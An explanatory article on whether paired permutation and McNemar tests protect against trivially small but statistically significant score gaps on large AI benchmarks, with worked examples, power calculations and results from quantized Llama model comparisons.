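# Do Permutation Tests Guard Against Trivially Small Score Differences on Large AI Benchmarks?

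## What a significance test on benchmark scores asks

Developers, buyers and researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU-Pro, for instance, has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subject areas, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. When two models score close together, an evaluator can run a significance test, which calculates how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. In a permutation test, which is one kind of significance test, the evaluator repeatedly swaps the two models' scores at random and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the real one. On a benchmark with tens of thousands of questions, a difference of a fraction of a percentage point can be highly significant, and readers may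 then assume it is important.

### Items, gaps and disagreements

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. Suppose that models A and B answer the same 1,000 items, and that every answer counts as either right or wrong:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 645 | 55 |
| **A wrong** | 45 | 255 |

On a benchmark of 1,000 items, model A gets 700 right (70.0%) and model B gets 690 (69.0%). The gap between their mean scores is 1.0 percentage point. This gap equals the average paired difference, which is A's score minus B's on each item. The paired difference is +1 on the 55 items that only A gets right, −1 on the 45 that only B gets right, and 0 on the other 900, so it averages 10/1,000, or one percentage point.

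The discordance rate is the share of items that exactly one of the two models gets right, here 10%. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) call it the flip probability in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, and Singh (2026) calls it churn in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*. It is usually much larger than the gap between the two scores. Singh compared two methods of compressing the same model on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems, repeating the compression five times with different calibration data. The average scores were 74.28% and 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points, but 9.12% of answers were right only under one method and 8.54% only under the other. Across 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models with a baseline, the median discordance rate was 12%, about five times the median gap. The two scores were identical in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those the models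 got different items right.

### Why test a number that is already known?

A answered ten more of the 1,000 items in the table correctly than B did. A significance test is useful only if those items represent something larger, because the count already establishes A's lead on the items themselves.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual answer, which is to treat the items as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The benchmark score then estimates the score on that item population. Kübler and colleagues make the same assumption but acknowledge that people may have picked the examples by hand. The item population is partly imagined, because few benchmark authors have a complete list of possible questions to sample from, and many collect whatever exams, web pages or software issues they can find.

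The assumption still matches how people use scores. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that when a model answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, hardly anyone cares about those particular questions. People report the score because they expect it to carry over to more questions of the same kind, and then to an ability such as reasoning or coding. A significance test bears only on the first step. If the questions measure the wrong ability, adding more of them only makes that measurement more precise.

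Once the items count as a sample, the gap has a margin of uncertainty. Another 1,000 items from the same population would have given a somewhat different gap, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. It equals the standard deviation of the paired differences divided by the square root of the number of items. With right/wrong scoring, discordance rate $d$, gap $g$ and $n$ items, this becomes

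$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d - g^2}{n}}$$

For the table, the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.10 - 0.0001)/1000}$, or 1.0 point. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the gap, from about −1 to +3 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 2.1 points. Pairing reduces the standard error because the same items tend to be easy or hard for both models, and the subtraction removes that shared variation.

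### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the technical report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). The report distinguishes two quantities that a single percentage can represent. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance across all potential questions similar to those.

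Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different error bars. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from which questions happen to be in the benchmark and a part that comes from a model answering the same question differently on different runs. Both parts count towards uncertainty about generalized accuracy, but only the variation between runs counts for benchmark accuracy, since anyone who repeats the evaluation will use the same questions. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. It scores exactly 50% every time, so its benchmark accuracy is certain. On 1,000 items, the standard formula would still give that score a standard error of 1.6 points, which would be correct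 for the model's accuracy on new problems.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge questions). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The balance between variance within questions and variance between questions also differs by task. The models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables of data) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are valid). On "Penguins in a Table", they were more consistent on each individual question but varied more between questions than on "Formal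 Fallacies".

The paper also proposes narrowing the intervals for generalized accuracy by fitting a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates a difficulty for every question and an ability for every AI model. This requires further assumptions about how difficulty varies, which the evaluator has to check.

NIST leaves the choice of target to the evaluator. Miller, and Kübler and colleagues, treat a comparison of two models on the same problems as a question about an item population, while Ye treats it as a question about the fixed benchmark. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) also takes the benchmark as the whole population, and there the uncertainty comes from questions that the evaluator has not run. The fixed benchmark is an awkward target for small gaps because, if each model gives the same answers on every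 run, a one-item lead in benchmark accuracy is certain, however many items there are. Anyone who concludes from a score that "A is better than B" at mathematics or coding is making a claim about other questions too, and the item population is the right target for that claim.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and the two kinds of error

The null hypothesis, which the evaluator tries to refute, is that the gap in the item population is zero. With right/wrong scoring, this implies that when the models disagree on an item, either one is equally likely to be right. Kübler and colleagues base their test on this implication. If the null hypothesis is true, the 100 disagreements in the table are like 100 tosses of a fair coin, of which 55 came up A. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 37% of the time.

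That 0.37 is the p-value. In *The ASA Statement on p values Context Process and Purpose* (2017), the American Statistical Association informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The coin-toss calculation is an exact version of a test that the statistician McNemar introduced in 1947. A permutation test gives almost the same p-value on right/wrong scores, as Kübler and colleagues confirmed, and it also works on scores that can't be treated as coin tosses. The evaluation software *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) offers it for complex metrics that have no ready-made formula.

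A p-value is calculated by assuming that the two models are equal, so a p-value of 0.37 does not mean there is a 37% chance that they are. It also does not measure the size of the gap, since a large gap on few items and a small gap on many items can produce the same p-value.

Evaluators usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, a threshold to which Kübler and colleagues attach "no deeper meaning". It sets the false-positive rate, which is how often a result is significant when there is no real difference. About five out of 100 comparisons between equally good models will come out significant, but this rate applies only when the true gap is zero.

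Power is how often a test detects a difference of a stated size that does exist. For a paired comparison at the 5% threshold, the smallest gap that a test will detect 80% of the time is approximately

$$2.8\sqrt{d/n}$$

In the example this comes to 2.8 points, so a true gap of one point would usually go undetected. Miller works through a case where scores can take any value between 0 and 1, and finds that detecting a three-point gap with 80% power takes 969 independent items. He suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, has only 322 test items. Its five best fine-tuned systems disagreed on 3.6% of items on average. At a stricter 1% threshold, the benchmark could detect only differences of at least 3.6 points between them, and the largest gap was 2.8.

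### Where the large samples are

Item counts vary by a factor of several hundred. The counts come from the inventory of 84 benchmarks in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, except those for MMLU-Pro and the pooled suite, which come from Kübler and colleagues. The last column uses the formula above with a discordance rate of 10%.

| Benchmark | Content | Items | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
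| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | 500 | 4.0 points |
| BigCodeBench | Programming with code libraries | 1,140 | 2.6 points |
| BFCL v3 | Calling software functions | 4,751 | 1.3 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice knowledge and reasoning | 12,032 | 0.8 points |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | Six benchmarks, pooled | 25,282 | 0.6 points |
| KMMLU | Korean exam questions | 35,030 | 0.5 points |
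| BBQ | Social bias, multiple choice | 58,492 | 0.4 points |

Most benchmarks for AI agents have relatively few items because each item is a long episode in a software environment. Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line, has 89 tasks. Multiple-choice exams and pooled suites have the most items. In a pooled suite, an evaluator combines the results of several benchmarks as if they were one. Every item gets equal weight, so the largest benchmark has the most influence on the score. MMLU-Pro, for example, makes up nearly half of the six-benchmark suite. Closely related models, such as a model and its compressed copy, often disagree on far fewer than 10% of items, which makes even smaller score gaps detectable.

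### Two meanings of inflated significance

Multiplying every cell of the first table by ten gives 10,000 items and 1,000 disagreements, of which A wins 550. The gap is still one point, but the p-value falls from 0.37 to about 0.002.

That table, with the same counts and p-value, could arise in two ways. In the first, someone writes 9,000 new questions of the same kind, and the models perform on them as they did before. The test then has more evidence and correctly detects a gap of about one point, though whether one point matters is a separate question. In the second, someone copies the original questions so that each appears ten times. The copies add no evidence, but the calculation treats each one as a fresh coin toss, so more than half of all comparisons between equally good models would come out significant at a nominal 5% level.

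People complain of "inflated significance" in both situations. A real but trivial gap is a problem of interpretation. *Too Big to Fail*, a commentary on information-systems research, warns that p-values go quickly to zero in very large samples. It surveyed large-sample studies and found that many relied on little more than a low p-value and the direction of the effect to support their hypotheses. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) gives evaluators of medical AI the same warning. Among language models, Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.3 70B with part of its computation in 8-bit numbers and saw its pooled score fall by 0.29 points over 20,282 items. A one-sided test for a decline gave a p-value of 0.025. They present this as a success for their method, and it is a success at detection. They also note that a model can remain useful despite some loss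 of accuracy if it becomes cheaper or faster to run. A decision therefore needs a margin, the smallest gap that would matter, which the p-value does not provide.

A false detection comes from a violated assumption. Benchmarks rarely contain exact duplicate questions, but several questions about one passage can act as partial duplicates. Leaked test questions in a model's training data and chance variation between runs can also produce a gap that would not reappear on new questions or in a new run. A stricter threshold for what counts as a large gap does not correct the calculation in these cases, and a trivial gap is still trivial when the calculation is correct.

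A permutation test compares the observed gap with the gaps in shuffled versions of the actual scores, which could seem a stricter standard for a tiny difference than a textbook formula. It also doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, so it has fewer assumptions that could be wrong. Whether each of these features might help with either problem has to be checked separately, starting with what the shuffle does to the scores.

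## How to run a paired permutation test, and what it guarantees

A paired permutation test needs the two models' scores on every item, because the two overall percentages do not show where the models disagree. The evaluator then follows five steps:

1. Subtract model B's score from model A's on each item. The average of these paired differences is the observed gap.
2. Toss a fair coin for each item. On heads, swap the two models' scores on that item, which flips the sign of its paired difference. On tails, change nothing.
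3. Average the new differences to get a shuffled gap.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $m$ times with fresh coin tosses, and count the shuffled gaps that are at least as far from zero as the observed gap. Call this count $b$.
5. Report the p-value $(b+1)/(m+1)$.

If $D_i$ is the paired difference on item $i$ and there are $n$ items, each shuffled gap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i D_i$$

where each $\varepsilon_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Step 4 counts large gaps in both directions, which makes the test two-sided. Kübler and colleagues only want to detect a decline, so they use a one-sided test, which counts one direction.

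The extra 1 in step 5 counts the observed scores, which are one of the arrangements the coin tosses could have produced. Including it makes the p-value valid for any number of shuffles, because if the null hypothesis is true, the observed gap is equally likely to take any rank among the $m+1$ gaps (see the review *Randomization Inference*, Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2025). Without it, a gap that no shuffle reached would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify (*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026).

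The smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/(m+1)$. This limit matters when an evaluator runs many tests and lowers the significance threshold to compensate. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) reports 90 comparisons of models on a financial language task, and the strictest threshold after correction is 0.05/90, or about 0.0006. No result could have passed it with fewer than about 1,800 shuffles, and the paper uses 100,000. Extra shuffles make the p-value more precise but add no evidence about the models, which can only come from more items.

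### Eight disagreements, worked in full

Suppose that two models disagree on eight items, and that A is right on seven of them. There are $2^8 = 256$ ways to assign signs to eight differences, few enough to list them all:

| Split of the eight items | Lead, in items | Number of sign patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 8–0 or 0–8 | 8 | 2 |
| 7–1 or 1–7 | 6 | 16 |
| 6–2 or 2–6 | 4 | 56 |
| 5–3 or 3–5 | 2 | 112 |
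| 4–4 | 0 | 70 |

The observed lead is six items, and 18 of the 256 patterns have a lead of six or more in either direction, so the two-sided p-value is 18/256, or about 0.07. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator is unnecessary because the full list already includes the observed pattern.

Each additional item doubles the number of patterns, so evaluators soon have to switch to random shuffles. The Python library presented in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) lists every pattern for up to 12 items. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) lists every pattern for up to 20 programming tasks (about a million patterns) and draws 100,000 at random for its set of 36 tasks.

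The calculation above left out the items on which both models were right or both were wrong. These items have a paired difference of zero, so flipping its sign doesn't affect the p-value. The p-value is 0.07 whether the eight disagreements come from a benchmark of ten items, where the accuracy gap is 60 percentage points, or one of 50,000, where it is 0.012 points.

With right/wrong scores, then, the sign flips amount to one fair coin toss per disagreement. If the leading model is right on $w$ of the $k$ disagreements, the two-sided p-value is

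$$p = 2\sum_{j=w}^{k}\binom{k}{j}\frac{1}{2^{k}}$$

unless the split is even, in which case it is 1. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, also called a binomial test. Any statistics package can calculate it directly, so nobody needs to shuffle right/wrong scores at all. McNemar's original version approximates the same p-value by dividing the squared lead by the number of disagreements and looking the result up in a chi-square table. For a 7–1 split the statistic is 36/8 = 4.5, which gives a p-value of 0.034. The approximation is poor here because eight disagreements are too few for it.

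Kübler and colleagues show that deleting items on which the models agree leaves the ratio of signal to noise unchanged. To save computing time, they recommend removing items on which the models are unlikely to disagree. In their experiments, they could drop almost half of MMLU-Pro and keep most of the items that produce disagreements. However, deleting items changes the reported gap. If an evaluator drops half of the items, and the models agreed on all the dropped ones, the gap in percentage points doubles while the p-value stays the same. To judge whether a gap is large enough to matter, evaluators should therefore calculate it on the full benchmark.

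### When the false-positive rate is exact

The reasoning behind these tests goes back to an experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935. A colleague claimed to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea was poured first. Fisher prepared four cups each way and served the eight in random order. There are 70 ways to choose which four cups had the milk first, so someone who was only guessing would get them all right with probability 1/70.

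Fisher chose the order at random, so all 70 arrangements were equally likely. In a benchmark comparison, nothing is assigned at random, because both models answer every item. The test relies instead on exchangeability, the assumption that if the null hypothesis is true, swapping the two models' labels on any selection of items leaves the joint probability distribution of all the scores unchanged. Ritzwoller and colleagues call the general form of this condition the randomization hypothesis.

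If the labels are exchangeable, a test at the 5% threshold has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, for any number of items and any scoring method, even if the scores aren't normally distributed. Hoeffding's 1952 proof considers every version of the scores that label swaps can produce, including the observed one. By the definition of the p-value, at most 5% of these versions have a gap that would give a p-value of 0.05 or less. Under exchangeability, the observed scores are equally likely to be any of the versions, so the chance that their p-value is 0.05 or less is also at most 5%.

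The false-positive rate is often below 5% because the score gap can take only certain values. With eight disagreements, only an 8–0 split is significant, and that happens in 0.8% of comparisons between equal models. With 100 disagreements, the split must be at least 61–39, which gives a rate of 3.5%. With 1,000 disagreements, the rate is about 4.6%. Ritzwoller and colleagues describe a version that settles borderline cases by a further random draw, which brings the rate to exactly 5%.

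Exchangeability places no limit on how similar the two models' scores on an item can be. Swapping the scores keeps them paired, so it preserves any effect of the item's difficulty that they share.

Links between different items do break the assumption. Suppose the benchmark contains the same question twice and each model answers both copies identically. If the models disagree, the copies contribute +2 or −2 to A's lead, never 0. Tossing a separate coin for each copy gives 0 half the time, so the variance of this contribution is 2 among the shuffles instead of 4. The shuffled gaps therefore lie too close to zero, and the p-value comes out too small. Swapping the labels on both copies together would preserve the link, which is why *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, flips the signs of whole families of related tasks.

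### The strict null and the weak null

Exchangeability is a stronger claim than equal average scores. The strict null hypothesis is that the models' labels are interchangeable, while the weak null hypothesis is only that the mean paired difference is zero. Statisticians have argued over a similar distinction since the 1930s. *Studentized sensitivity analysis for the sample average treatment effect* (Fogarty, 2016) describes how Fisher wanted to test whether a treatment had no effect on anyone, while Jerzy Neyman recommended testing whether its average effect was zero. In 1935, Neyman suggested that tests built for Fisher's hypothesis could go wrong when only the average effect was zero.

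The strict null holds for two runs of the same model that differ only in their random seeds. It rarely holds for two different models, because one may be better at algebra and the other at law even if their averages match. An evaluator who compares overall scores cares about the weak null, so the exact guarantee could seem to cover the wrong hypothesis.

For right/wrong scores, this does not matter. If two models have equal accuracy, paired differences of +1 and −1 are equally likely, and the sign flips require only this symmetry. The model that is better at algebra and the one that is better at law meet this condition, provided the items are independent draws from a population covering both subjects.

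With graded scores, such as partial credit or rubric marks, one of the two hypotheses can be true while the other is false. Suppose that A scores 10 points below B on 90% of items and 90 points above B on the other 10%. The mean difference is zero, but the differences are far from symmetric. A benchmark of ten such items has a 35% chance of including none of the items that A wins. All ten differences then have the same sign, and the p-value is 2/1,024. The test therefore declares a difference about 35% of the time, even though the models are equal on average. The false-positive rate is about 7% with 100 items and close to 5% with 1,000.

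The rate settles at 5% because the shuffled gaps end up with the right variance. Each term $\varepsilon_i D_i$ averages zero over the coin tosses, and its square is always $D_i^2$. For $n$ independent items, the variance of the shuffled gap is therefore the sum of the squared differences divided by $n^2$, which in a large sample is close to

$$\frac{E[D^2]}{n}$$

where $E$ denotes an average over the item population. The actual variance of the observed gap, from one sample of items to another, is

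$$\frac{E[D^2] - (E[D])^2}{n}$$

If the mean difference $E[D]$ is zero, the two variances are equal. The central limit theorem makes both distributions approximately normal (bell-shaped) in large samples, so they have the same 5% cut-offs. Ritzwoller and colleagues conclude that the test is valid in large samples without assuming symmetry.

Heß and Schmidt (2026) reach the same result in *Don't Drop the Singletons*, a paper on experiments with pairs of people or households. They mention an exception: if researchers sample people one at a time and then match similar people into pairs, the sign flips can overstate the variance, making the test too cautious. Benchmarks involve no such matching, because each item already comes with both models' scores.

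When the true gap is not zero, the shuffled variance is too large, but only slightly for small gaps. With a discordance rate of 10% and a gap of one point, $E[D^2]$ is 0.1000 and the variance of $D$ is 0.0999. The spread of the shuffled gaps is therefore almost exactly the standard error from the textbook formula. Both shrink at the same rate as items are added, so comparing a gap with shuffled scores is no stricter than comparing it with that standard error.

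### Shuffling scores across items

When an evaluator cannot match scores item by item, perhaps because the models answered different questions, the usual alternative is an unpaired label shuffle. It pools all the scores and randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes. This test is also exact if the two models' scores have identical distributions. If only the means are equal, it can fail to control the false positive rate no matter how many items there are, as Chung and Romano (2013) explain in *Exact and Asymptotically Robust Permutation Tests*.

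Let $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ be the variances of the two models' scores, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ the numbers of items. With equal means, the true variance of the gap and the variance among the shuffles are approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_B} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_A}$$

In effect, the shuffle pairs each model's variance with the other model's sample size. The two expressions agree only if the models have equal sample sizes or equal variances.

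Suppose two models, A and B, both average 50% on a graded benchmark. A's scores have a standard deviation of 50 points and B's of 10 points, and the evaluator ran A on 500 items and B on 5,000. The gap between their average scores then has a true standard error of 2.2 points, but the shuffled gaps have a standard deviation of only 0.8. About 46% of such comparisons would come out significant. If the evaluator had instead run A on 5,000 items and B on 500, the shuffled gaps would vary more than the true gap does, and almost no comparisons would come out significant.

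Chung and Romano fix the test by studentizing, which means dividing the gap in the real data and in every shuffle by its own estimated standard error. In large samples, this ratio has the same distribution in the real data as in the shuffles, and the test stays exact when the two score distributions are identical. Their simulations compare medians, where equal group sizes do not prevent the failure. In one simulation, they drew 401 observations from each of two normal distributions with the same median but different spreads. A nominal 5% test rejected 22% of the time before studentizing and 5.3% after.

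The paired test doesn't need that correction. Flipping signs never changes the sum of the squared differences, so a sign pattern with a larger gap also has a larger ratio of gap to standard error. Ranking the sign patterns by either quantity therefore gives the same p-value.

*Marginal homogeneity tests with panel data* (Bugni, Bunting and Ren, 2024) studies tests of whether repeated measurements on the same units have the same distribution. Shuffling within units without studentizing works in large samples for two measurements but not for more than two, so an evaluator who shuffles the scores of three or more models at once should use a studentized statistic.

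Unpaired shuffles are safer with right/wrong scores, because models with equal accuracy also have equal variance, but they have less power than paired ones. Chandrahas used an unpaired shuffle to compare nine models on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with 14,042 questions, because only their overall accuracies were public. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A paired test might well have detected that gap, because its standard error is smaller.

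The results also show the lower limit on p-values. Gaps of 1.5 and 6.2 points both have a corrected p-value of 0.0036. That is 36 times 0.0001, the smallest uncorrected p-value that about 10,000 shuffles can produce.

### How well the tests hold their rate in simulations

Simulations can check how closely a test keeps to its nominal false-positive rate. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, simulated pairs of models on 500 right/wrong items, using five combinations of accuracy and correlation and 1,500 trials for each. Kotawala then repeated the exercise with true gaps chosen so that a large-sample formula predicted 80% power:

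| Test | Largest deviation from a 5% false-positive rate | Median power |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar, chi-square | 0.9 points | 79% |
| McNemar, exact (same as sign flips) | 1.1 points | 76% |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.8 points | 79% |
| McNemar, continuity-corrected | 1.1 points | 76% |
| Paired bootstrap | 0.9 points | 79% |

The mid-p version counts only half the probability of splits exactly as uneven as the observed one, which lowers the p-value. For the 7–1 split, it gives 10/256, or 0.039, instead of 0.07. The continuity correction raises the p-value of the chi-square version. The paired bootstrap redraws the items with replacement many times and calls the gap significant if the middle 95% of the redrawn gaps excludes zero. With 1,500 trials, each false-positive rate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the deviations in the table are small.

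The choice between these tests rarely matters on a large benchmark, except when the p-value is close to the significance threshold. Kotawala found one such case among published scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 items. The chi-square test gave a p-value of 0.049, and the exact test gave 0.054. An evaluator who treats the difference between these p-values as meaningful is relying too much on the threshold.

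*Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical AI agents, simulates an agent's decisions on the same medical cases under two conditions. When the condition had no effect on any case, the exact McNemar test rejected at most 2.9% of the time. In another simulation, the condition changed the probability of a given decision by 10 percentage points in opposite directions on different cases. These effects cancelled out, so the weak null was true even though individual cases were affected, and the test rejected between 0% and 5.2% of the time.

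*Measured or Real?* (2026) uses real benchmark items instead of simulated ones. It randomly reassigns the models' scores within each item, which makes every true gap zero, and then checks how often at least one pair of models still appears to differ. On four question-answering benchmarks, with 200 reassignments each, this happened between 5.0% (OpenBookQA) and 7.0% (MMLU) of the time. With a standard error of 1.5 to 1.8 points, these rates are compatible with the intended 5%. However, reassigning each item separately also removes any link between one item's paired difference and another's, so this check cannot reveal false positives caused by related items.

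Bootstrap confidence intervals are less reliable on small benchmarks. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 items to choose the default methods for the evalstats software package, and found that the intervals were too narrow in almost every case. On paired right/wrong scores, none of the bootstrap methods reached its stated coverage even at 100 items, although Kotawala's version was well calibrated at 500. Arawjo recommends the mid-p McNemar test for right/wrong scores and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for numeric ones.

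The second recommendation does not apply to large benchmarks with graded scores. The Wilcoxon test replaces the paired differences with their ranks by size, so it does not test whether the mean gap is zero. In the earlier example, A loses by 10 points on 90% of items and wins by 90 points on the rest. With 50,000 items, the Wilcoxon test would almost certainly give a significant result in favour of B, although the two means are equal.

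### Compared with a t-test at 50,000 items

The standard alternative is the paired t-test, which divides the gap by its standard error and uses a bell curve to convert the ratio into a p-value. Suppose models A and B answer 50,000 items and disagree on 5,000, of which A wins 2,575 and B wins 2,425. For this gap of 0.3 percentage points, the t-test gives a p-value of 0.034, and the exact sign-flip test gives 0.035.

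The two methods also have nearly the same power. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that, in large samples of normally distributed differences, the sign-flip test detects small effects as often as the best available test that assumes normality. The permutation test's main advantage is that it doesn't assume a bell curve, but with thousands of disagreements the average follows one anyway. At 50,000 items it therefore has almost no advantage over a t-test, and it gives no extra protection against a trivially small gap. Both methods test only whether the gap is zero, unless the evaluator shuffles around a margin instead of around zero.

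The exact test still matters when two models disagree on very few items in a large benchmark, as can happen with a model and a lightly compressed copy. If they disagree on only eight of the 50,000 items and split them 7–1, the t-test again gives a p-value of 0.034, while the exact test gives 0.07. Whether the approximation is safe depends on the number of disagreements, and Chandrahas's library switches its McNemar test to the exact version when there are fewer than 25.

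## What happens to the p-value as items are added

On a large benchmark, the sign-flip test and the t-test give almost the same p-value, so one formula describes how both behave as the benchmark grows. Suppose that models A and B disagree on $k$ items and that A wins $L$ more of these disagreements than B. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is a fair coin toss, so the lead averages zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k}$. The test depends on the ratio

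$$z = \frac{L}{\sqrt{k}}$$

With $n$ items, a gap of $g$ and a discordance rate of $d$, the lead is $ng$ and the number of disagreements is $nd$. Substituting these gives

$$z \approx g\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}$$

Here $g$ and $d$ are fractions, so a gap of half a percentage point is 0.005. Kübler and colleagues derive the same expression from the central limit theorem. Under a normal distribution, a $z$ of 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.05. For graded scores, the average squared paired difference replaces $d$.

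### A half-point gap at six benchmark sizes

If the gap and the discordance rate stay the same, quadrupling the number of items doubles $z$. The table uses an observed gap of 0.5 points, and its last column gives the p-value when the two models disagree on only 2% of items.

| Items | $z$ at 10% discordance | p-value at 10% | Power at 10%, if the true gap is 0.5 points | p-value at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
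| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 8% | 0.26 |
| 5,000 | 1.12 | 0.26 | 20% | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 1.58 | 0.11 | 35% | 0.0004 |
| 25,000 | 2.50 | 0.012 | 71% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50,000 | 3.54 | 0.0004 | 94% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 100,000 | 5.00 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 99.9% | 5 × 10⁻²⁹ |

The gap becomes significant at about 15,400 items when discordance is 10%, and at about 3,100 when it is 2%. The p-value for this gap depends only on the ratio of the number of items to the discordance rate, so 10,000 items at 2% give the same p-value as 50,000 at 10%.

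The table includes a power column because the observed gap will rarely equal the true one. With 1,000 items, the standard error is one point, so the weaker model would score higher about 30% of the time. With 50,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.14 points, and most samples give a significant result.

The effect of discordance is easy to find on real leaderboards. Kotawala compared neighbouring models among the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 items. Homer-Qwen2.5-72B led ultiima-72B-v1.5 by 0.91 points, and ultiima led Qwen2.5-72B by 0.86. Although the gaps are almost the same, the p-value is 0.000007 for the first pair and 0.008 for the second, about a thousand times larger. The first pair was discordant on 4.9% of items and the second on 12.2%.

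### Why every consistent test does this

*Any P-Value Distinguishable from Zero is Insufficiently Informative* (2015), an essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, explains why a different test would not help. A test is consistent if, given enough data, it almost always detects a real difference while keeping its false-positive rate as low as the user likes. If two models really differ, a consistent test will eventually call the difference significant at any threshold, whether 5%, 0.1% or lower. The p-value must therefore go to zero as items are added.

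The permutation test of a zero gap is consistent, meaning that it will detect any real gap given enough items. Even a gap of 0.01 points would become significant with about 38 million items at 10% discordance. A test that kept a real half-point gap insignificant at every benchmark size would lack this property.

Shalizi also calculates that in large samples the p-value shrinks exponentially, at a rate of half the squared ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. For paired scores with gap $g$ and discordance $d$, that rate is about $g^2/2d$ per item. With the half-point gap, the p-value falls by a factor of ten for roughly every 18,000 items added at 10% discordance, or every 3,700 at 2%.

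If the true gap is exactly zero, the observed gap shrinks as fast as its standard error and $z$ stays around the same size, so adding independent items does not create false detections.

### Compressed models on 25,282 items

The experiments by Kübler and colleagues include comparisons where the true gap should be zero and others where it probably is not. They ran several language models and altered versions of them on the same items from the six-benchmark Open LLM Leaderboard v2 suite. Most alterations were forms of quantization, which stores or processes a model's numbers with fewer bits than the 16 used in the originals, to save memory and time. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they left out the mathematics benchmark because a formatting mismatch had pushed even the original's score close to zero. This reduced the suite from 25,282 items to 20,282.

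Four alterations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama were theoretically lossless: repeating the run with the same command, running the model with different software, using one GPU instead of eight, and using an older type of GPU. The table gives these four results and some of the others. Negative drops are improvements, and the p-values come from a one-sided test for a decline on the pooled items.

| Model and alteration | Drop in points | Discordance rate | p-value |
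|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, repeated run | −0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, different software | −0.08 | 2.8% | 0.79 |
| Llama 8B, one GPU | −0.01 | 2.4% | 0.56 |
| Llama 8B, older GPUs | −0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit floating point | −0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights | 0.11 | 4.5% | 0.21 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention | 0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 12.6% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
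| Llama 70B, 8-bit floating point (dynamic) | 0.20 | 3.2% | 0.06 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit attention | 0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | 0.61 | 4.2% | 0.00001 |

The test correctly flagged none of the four lossless variants, even though rounding errors changed 1.3% to 2.8% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. The test was one-sided and could flag only declines, while all four variants scored slightly higher than the original. A two-sided test would not have flagged them either. In the largest change, on the older GPUs, 363 answers became right and 327 became wrong, which gives a p-value of about 0.18.

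Four comparisons are too few to establish a false-positive rate. A test with a 20% false-positive rate would still produce no false positives in four independent comparisons 41% of the time. The paper's simulations give stronger evidence, with 1,000 repetitions per setting and up to 20 tasks per repetition. When the models were equally good, the pooled test flagged a decline in about 5% of repetitions or fewer.

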